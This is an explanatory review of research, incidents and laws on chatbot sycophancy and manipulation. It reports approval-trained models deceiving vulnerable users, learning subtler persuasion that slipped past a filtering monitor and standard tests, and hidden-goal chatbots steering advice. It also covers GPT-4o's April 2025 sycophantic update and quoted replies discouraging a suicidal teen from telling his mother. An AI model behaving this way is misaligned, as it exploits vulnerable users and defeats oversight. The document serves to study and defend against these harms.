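The researchers also had one version of the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often planned to deceive users for the users' own benefit. This suggests intent, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent.

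### Why the remedies mostly failed

One remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, the model remained almost as harmful in the therapy-like conversations. But it scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on them might have believed the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o mini, filter out conversations it judged harmful before they could be used for training. This often reduced the harm but did not reliably remove it. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about whether a booking had worked and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users would eventually have discovered that a booking had failed, but they might never have suspected the remark about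 the weather. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed most of the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores were the same as before training. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour, and a random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only about two with vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of messages used in training. That may be good advice for developers, but outside auditors usually can't see those messages.

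### Evidence from real people

In a study from about the same time, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on approval in reading comprehension and programming tasks, then had people check the answers. The models did not get better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often. Those tasks don't involve confiding, so the study supports the general mechanism without showing that it harms people who confide in chatbots.

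In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer versions made more factual errors and endorsed more of users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. The researchers trained the models on warmly worded replies, not on ratings, so a developer could create the same problem just by aiming for a friendlier tone.

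*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study led from Stanford University, examined how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. The researchers compared the replies of 11 leading models with people's responses to similar questions. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone.

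The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot and exchanged eight messages with it. The sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

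That last result adds what the simulations lacked, which is evidence that real people approve of advice that makes a quarrel harder to mend. A developer who trained on their ratings would therefore reward sycophancy. But the experiments measured what people intended to do after a short exchange, not whether they apologised. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict, in which case agreeing with them did no harm, although the chatbot couldn't determine this from one side of the story.

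### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated its personality several times before rolling out another update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how ChatGPT gave affirmations to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

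By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift, and memory made the effects worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI emphasized "short-term feedback".

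OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been added to the training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at earning approval. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches.

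The episode is the best real example of the mechanism, but it is not a clean test, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The resulting behaviour was also easy to see, since users complained within days. The simulations suggest a version that flattered only its most dependent users would have been much harder to catch.

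OpenAI said it had learned that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o in particular. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many objected that the company restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although a company that measured only what users wanted would have had a reason to keep it.

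### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide that April, aged 16. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) quotes many of his conversations with GPT-4o. These quotations are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, although the family's lawyers selected them. The complaint also makes claims about why ChatGPT replied as it did and what happened as a result, which the family would have to prove.

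The quoted conversations begin with homework in September 2024. Later that autumn, Adam told ChatGPT about loneliness, anxiety and feeling numb after his grandmother and dog died. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. It said that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". In March, Adam told it that nobody else knew he had attempted suicide.

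Some of ChatGPT's replies discouraged Adam from telling his family. After he described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about such pain for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". It also offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to in person, or to keep the matter "just us".

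In other replies, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to, and it sometimes suggested that he seek help or gave him crisis resources. The complaint calls these resources perfunctory and alleges that ChatGPT also gave him information about methods of suicide.

The family's central allegation is that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through memory, human-like empathy and sycophancy, and that these replies were the result. Memory was on by default, and the family alleges that the chatbot used what it stored about Adam to keep him engaged, but not to recognise that he was in danger. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. According to the complaint, he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March.

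The complaint also counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. This comparison is hard to interpret, because chatbots usually write more than their users and the count would include any reply that urged him to get help. As evidence of sycophancy, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update, which it released two weeks after Adam died. An earlier version could also have been sycophantic, and OpenAI says it had been discussing that risk for a while, but the admission does not establish that it was.

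In October 2025 the family amended the complaint. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, it now accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct rather than recklessness, alleging that the company twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. TIME quotes the guidelines at issue, which in 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. By May 2024 they stated that it "should not change or quit the conversation", while also forbidding it to encourage self-harm.

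The change is documented, but the motive is disputed. A company might write such a rule to increase engagement or to avoid abandoning a suicidal person in the middle of a conversation. Internal documents or testimony could help a court decide between these explanations.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility, and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that people had ignored his repeated requests for help.

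Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's filing as saying that a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI pointed to Adam's statements that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT. The complaint supports part of this, as it quotes him saying that the thoughts began when he was about 11.

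According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. This seems the least persuasive part of OpenAI's answer, since a person in crisis is unlikely to follow terms of use, and OpenAI had anticipated such conversations in its own guidelines.

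OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. A December update to the page said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The fuller record matters because both sides' main claims about the chats could be true. The chatbot could have recommended help 100 times and still advised Adam against telling his mother on the few occasions when he was deciding whether to, so counting the referrals would not show which replies influenced him.

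### Where the cases stand

A trial probably won't start soon. In February 2026, over the Raines' objection, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined their case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge could take over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death or OpenAI is liable for it.

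The number of cases has grown quickly. Swift (2026) reported in July that there were about two dozen and that lawyers expected at least 50 (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

These numbers support the allegations less than they seem to, because the explanation of what went wrong comes largely from the same few lawyers. The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. One law firm worked on both the Raine complaint and the request to coordinate the California cases, and the two documents describe GPT-4o's design in nearly the same words. Each case does concern a different person and different conversations.

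In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the advice is sound and applies equally to OpenAI's own filings.

### The earlier case against Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* got further on the legal questions but ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the app's characters, died by suicide. According to slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech and that product liability law does not cover a service like Character.AI.

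In May 2025 the federal judge in the case, Anne Conway, wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. She was deciding whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true, not whether they were true. The parties settled in January 2026, before any jury had considered what caused the death.

Character.AI sells close attachment as part of its product, but Adam Raine started using ChatGPT, a general assistant, for geometry and chemistry. If his parents' account is right, such an assistant can become a teenager's main confidant within months, even if no one chose it for that purpose. Both cases helped prompt new state laws on chatbots.

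### Why one case cannot show that a chatbot caused a death

Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote and when, but they can't show whether it caused a death, because they don't show what would have happened without it. Adam might have told his mother if ChatGPT had encouraged him to, or he might have told no one. People may also turn to a chatbot more often as their condition worsens, so rising use could be a sign of the crisis as well as a cause of it.

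ChatGPT's scale also makes it harder to tell from lawsuits whether it prevents more suicides than it contributes to. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever the chatbot told them. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT prevented 300 deaths in a year and contributed to 100, the 100 families might sue, but the 300 survivors would leave no court record. The lawsuits could look much the same if it had prevented 100 deaths and contributed to 300.

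California juries usually decide whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It need not be the only cause, so OpenAI could be liable even though Adam had been suicidal for years. A jury might reasonably give weight to replies that came just before he abandoned a plan to seek help. But the jury would only be judging what probably happened to one person. The verdict would not show how often chatbots contribute to suicides, or whether they prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

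The quoted replies remain troubling whatever caused the death. Given the information ChatGPT had at the time, it was bad advice to tell a suicidal teenager not to confide in his mother, and it would have been just as bad if he had ignored it and lived.

### Whether sycophancy can be manipulation when nobody intends it

Many people think manipulation is something a person does on purpose. On that view, a sycophantic chatbot can be dangerous without being manipulative, because the model and its developer may have no plan for the user. Requiring intent also keeps the definition from covering every influence that happens to work on a weakness, such as the smell from a bakery when passers-by are hungry.

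But training selects an approval-trained chatbot's replies for their effect on people, so they are unlike an accidental smell. Some orchids resemble female wasps closely enough to attract the males, which pollinate them. The orchids don't intend to deceive, but they have this resemblance because it fooled earlier wasps. Similarly, the model in the simulations encouraged dependent users because encouragement had earned approval from users like them. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead researchers on those simulations, had proposed a test along these lines with other colleagues in 2023. A system meets it by behaving as if it were trying to change a person covertly, whether or not it has intentions.

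Some sycophancy is manipulation, if manipulation means influence that hides its aim or exploits a weakness. A chatbot that calls every question excellent is merely irritating, but one that endorses Dana's angry message because upset people reward endorsement is exploiting her distress, even though no one told it to. A researcher could not distinguish this from ordinary bad advice by reading a single reply. They would have to send the same request with and without signs of distress and check whether the distress made the chatbot more agreeable.

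Intention matters more for deciding whom to blame. Klenk's idea that manipulators are careless about whether their influence helps people see good reasons seems to fit a company better than a model. A developer that trained on ratings in 2023 might have been surprised by the result, but since April 2025 no developer could plausibly claim that the risk was unknown. The Raines' product liability claims don't depend on OpenAI's intent, knowledge or carelessness. The tests are whether GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.

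## Studies of people who confide in chatbots in daily life

The lawsuits describe terrible outcomes but cannot show how common they are. Studies of ordinary users suggest that confiding in a chatbot changes most people's well-being very little over weeks or months, and that a small share of conversations could seriously mislead someone. Researchers have measured mood, loneliness, attachment, dependence and distorted beliefs, but none of these studies measured deliberate manipulation, so they provide no direct evidence of how often operators or advertisers exploit what people confide.

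### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

A team led from Stanford University has studied companion users in the most detail. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Of these users, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. (Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, a summary for the public, gives 244 donors.)

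The researchers averaged participants' answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging into a well-being score out of seven. 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, although 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who chose companionship scored about half a point lower than people who used the app just as intensively for other reasons (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70).

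For most people, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. That may be partly because the intensity scale measured pride in using the chatbots and regret at the thought of losing them, as well as time spent. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, the paper's coefficients imply almost no relationship between intensity and well-being.

The results for self-disclosure are more worrying. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those who were one standard deviation more willing to disclose (roughly the typical difference between people) scored about 0.3 points lower on well-being. Among everyone else, those who disclosed more scored slightly higher. But the first result comes from only about 130 people, and the difference between the two groups was not significant when the researchers used people's descriptions to identify who wanted companionship. Stanford's summary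 links disclosure to lower well-being in general and omits that the result applied only to people who mainly wanted companionship.

The number of friends and relatives with whom people could discuss private matters was more strongly related to well-being than any measure of chatbot use. Well-being scores were about half a point higher for each standard deviation increase in this number. People with fewer such contacts disclosed more to chatbots and were more likely to want companionship from them. Using chatbots for companionship did not detectably change the disadvantage of having few such contacts.

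Intensive chatbot use was more strongly associated with higher well-being among people with small social networks than among those with large ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. The results could also mean that chatbots help people who have few others to talk to.

### Why lonelier people may confide more

The Stanford survey questioned each person once, so it cannot show whether confiding in a chatbot made people unhappy. Suppose Dana loses touch with several friends after her break-up, feels miserable and starts talking to a chatbot every night. A survey that month would record low well-being, a small network and a lot of self-disclosure, even if the chatbot had no effect on her or helped a little. The university's summary nevertheless states that users with limited networks felt lonelier "after seeking emotional support from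 chatbots".

The donated chats may also be unrepresentative, because donors had used the app for longer, disclosed more, had lower well-being and were more often single than non-donors. In the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the text describes donors as heavier users, but the table shows that heavier users were less likely to donate. Donors also had to install a browser extension, and they could choose which chats to share and could remove sensitive passages.

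These chats therefore can't reliably show how common each topic is. Emotional and social support appeared in 80% of the donated sessions, but that category seems to include some fiction. In one published example, the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict. The chats do show that some people confide in fictional characters about very serious matters, including suicidal thoughts and childhood trauma.

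For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Disclosure in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being. But there was an indirect link, because people who disclosed more at the start tended to disclose more a year later, and those who did had slightly lower well-being. Together, the direct and indirect estimates amount to a difference in well-being of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is very small.

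People who were still using chatbots heavily also spent less time with others in person. The researchers measured both in the second survey, so chatbots may have displaced human company, or people who were already withdrawing may have used chatbots more. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, mostly because many had left the recruitment website. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using Character.AI, so many of them were not strongly attached to it.

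### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Randomised trials avoid the problem that unhappy people may choose to confide more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. One personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for.

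People who discussed personal topics ended the month 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who chose their own topics. They were also 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both differences are tiny, and the researchers adjusted them for time spent using ChatGPT, which the assigned topic had itself affected. Still, the trial gives little support to the idea that a few minutes of personal conversation a day makes people dependent.

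Text users revealed more about themselves than voice users did, and ended slightly lonelier and more dependent after the same adjustment. Typing may therefore not make people more guarded, although a few of the people interviewed about empathic chatbots typed instead of speaking as a precaution.

The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much longer than the required minimum to talk, so lonely people may have talked for longer. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Loneliness and socialising fell very slightly across the whole sample. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

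### Chatbots that seek a relationship

The four-week British trial that found little effect from memory was mainly about relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder, in five steps. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the person, while the coldest was formal and behaved like a tool. The researchers separately assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

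| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Personal compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood (0 to 100) | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts (0 to 100) | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Relationship-seeking models also made people about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when the week's conversations ended. But after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connections). The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably very small. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but this benefit faded over the weeks.

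People who discussed personal matters had marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with 1,506 people in a second trial who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics for a month improved, while those who discussed personal matters stayed about the same. The difference therefore looks more like a missed benefit than direct harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

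To check whether some people were becoming dependent, Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who liked the chatbot less as the month went on but grew sadder when the week's conversations ended. About 23% fitted this description. This is not the rate of addiction, because the categories depend on whether ratings rose or fell, so random fluctuations would put some people in this group anyway. The comparison between models is more informative. About one more person fitted the description for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For warm models and personal topics combined, it was one more for every 11.

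Moderately warm models produced the strongest attachment, and typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth. The warmest version put people off. On the first day people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only four, so a company that tested its chatbot on first impressions would overestimate how much people like warmth.

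### Evidence that confiding helps

The best evidence of benefit is for short-term relief. In earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which reviews this research, the relief is temporary and depends partly on users feeling heard. Temporary relief is still valuable to someone who feels desperate at night and has nobody to call.

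Chatbots built for treatment have produced longer-lasting improvements. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, those who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Waiting lists tend to make treatments look better than they are, because people on them get no extra attention. Clinicians also supervised Therabot's conversations, so the result doesn't carry over to a companion app or a general assistant. The review also found that structured mental health programmes helped lonelier people and those with less support most, and these people may have the most reason to confide.

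Using an ordinary AI companion for several weeks seems to bring little or no benefit on average. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. These results fit poorly with companies' claims that AI companions cure loneliness and with critics' claims that they are inherently addictive.

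In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These students had chosen to use the app and were judging its effect themselves, and there was no comparison group, so their accounts do not establish that Replika prevents suicide. A fair assessment still has to include them alongside the accounts of families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death.

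Confiding in a chatbot could also make people more or less likely to seek help from others. In the text version of the ChatGPT trial, a language model classified about 23% of the chatbot's messages as reminding people of the value of human connection, and 15% as suggesting a social activity. Fang and colleagues did not test whether people followed these suggestions. Many Character.AI users described emotional support and better moods, while others reported withdrawing from people. The effect probably depends on whether the user would otherwise have confided in another person.

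### How often Claude could mislead its users

Surveys and trials measure how people feel, but someone can feel fine while believing something false. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer app. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about it, makes judgements that do not reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Because a conversation rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured its potential to lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about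 a government plot would count as severe.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

These overall rates understate the risk for people who confide, because about 40% of the conversations concerned software, where problems were rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software.

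However, the threshold for "moderate" is fairly low. Regularly asking the chatbot what to do about significant decisions counts, so Dana might meet it by asking for advice about her debts and then about her former partner. Some of the 8% probably got good advice and were glad to have it.

When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. For example, a user might describe a partner's behaviour, and Claude would confirm that the partner was a narcissist after hearing only one side. Most of these users sought such validation. In some other conversations, users said they regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written.

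Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same low rate of severe potential to distort beliefs, about 76,000 conversations a day would have that potential (100 million × 0.00076). The estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, and that the ratings are accurate. It counts conversations rather than people, and one person in a crisis might account for dozens.

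Because the behaviour is so rare, small errors in the model's ratings could greatly change the count. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50,000 of the 76,000 would be mistakes. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that standard "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. The researchers may also have missed cases, because many people who acted on bad advice would never have returned to tell Claude. The figures are useful for comparing topics, but they only roughly indicate how many people come to harm.

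### What users thought of those conversations

Users tended to like the conversations that could mislead them. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because these users often expressed regret. People seem to penalise bad advice only when they recognise it as bad.

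This supports the concern about training on user approval with evidence from a real product, though the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that scores replies during Claude's training. It neither strongly favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies, so additional training signals may partly offset users' preference for such replies, but they do not reliably correct it.

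### Why a hidden aim would be hard to find

Anthropic runs the app that these conversations came from, so no outside company wrote Claude's instructions. On Character.AI, users can write instructions for characters that other people talk to, but the Stanford team did not investigate whether any of those characters had a hidden goal. In both four-week trials, the researchers controlled the chatbots and gave them nothing to sell.

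To find out how often operators steer people who confide in their chatbots, researchers would need the operators' instructions, or many conversations in which different users asked for similar advice. They would also need to know what users did next. A survey that asked people whether a chatbot had manipulated them would miss most cases if they noticed as rarely as participants in the hidden-goal experiments did. If Dana took out the expensive loan and was pleased with it, she would probably report that the chatbot had helped her, and a researcher who read her conversation could easily mistake it for ordinary financial advice.

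## Warnings and laws meant to protect users

Users rarely discover a chatbot's hidden aim by themselves, so telling them may help. In two experiments in 2026, warnings about a chatbot's aim or tactics cut its influence by half or more. But chatbot laws mostly require companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, which nearly everyone already knows. The rules that address manipulation either apply only to cases involving significant harm or protect only children.

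### Disclosing the aim as well as the machine

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of warning. In late July, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 government policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that this was its goal. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

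- The first group saw no warning.
- The second saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner during it, stating that they were talking to an AI.
- The third saw a longer card, which added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. It named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted some of its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no warning, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the longer card, which disclosed the intent. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). The label alone made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

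About 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% knew that they had talked to an AI.

Disclosing the intent seems to have worked by making people more critical. Those who saw the longer card scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they looked for flaws and argued back in their heads. They also felt five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but not significantly angrier. The researchers measured these reactions after people had given their final opinions, so they cannot confirm that arguing back caused the smaller change in opinion. People who saw the longer card also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives companies a reason not to disclose such aims voluntarily.

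Participants had to complete two rounds of chat before they could continue the survey, so they could not decline the conversation. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window as soon as they read such a card, so the trial may understate how much the card protects people. Others would get used to the card and stop reading it.

It is also uncertain how well the result applies to people who confide in chatbots. The researchers presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign, so even the group without a warning had a clue about its purpose. Someone who asks a familiar chatbot about a divorce has no such clue, so learning of a hidden aim might change their reaction more. But they might also dismiss the warning because they have trusted the chatbot for months. In the book-shopping experiment, advance notice and "Sponsored" labels had a weaker effect that was not statistically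 significant, so the wording and setting of a warning probably matter.

A warning can also make people resist good arguments. The chatbot in this trial used evidence to try to persuade people, and some who changed their minds may have been right to do so. Such resistance is a real drawback when a public health campaign uses the chatbot, but a smaller one when a lender with a secret commission does.

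### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that points out manipulative tactics as they appear, whereas a card shown in advance cannot identify which replies to distrust. In their trial, published in October, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money.

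About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a short tutorial and a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic and revealed the hidden incentive behind it.

People without the DISARM interface moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who had it. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). DISARM users also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Their willingness to act on its advice fell by less than their trust in it, so some people might still follow advice from a chatbot they no longer trust.

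About 40% of DISARM users' messages showed no resistance to the chatbot, although this figure includes messages sent before the first warning. Fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. More often, users disputed its reasoning, explained why the advice didn't suit them or asked for something more specific.

The trial cannot show how often such a system would raise false alarms, because the chatbot had to state which tactic and incentive it was about to use before each reply, and the interface displayed that information. No real manipulator would disclose this. The trial also had no group with an honest chatbot, so it could not measure how false warnings about honest advice would affect people.

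Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). DISARM therefore shows that accurate warnings could protect people, but it does not yet show how to produce them for someone else's chatbot. The researchers compared the whole interface only with no warning, so a plain notice about the hidden goal might have worked nearly as well as the tags.

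### When the main laws apply

| Law | Whom it protects | When it applies | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | Everyone | Since 2 February 2025, with fines since that August | National authorities can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) | Everyone | Since 2 August 2026 | National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
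| New York's companion law | Users of any age | Since 5 November 2025 | The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | Users of any age, with extra duties for known minors | Since 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California's Adam's Law | Under-18s | Mostly from 1 July 2027 | Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations; harmed children can sue |

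For the larger companies, the EU maximum is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulative AI. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" if they distort a person's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

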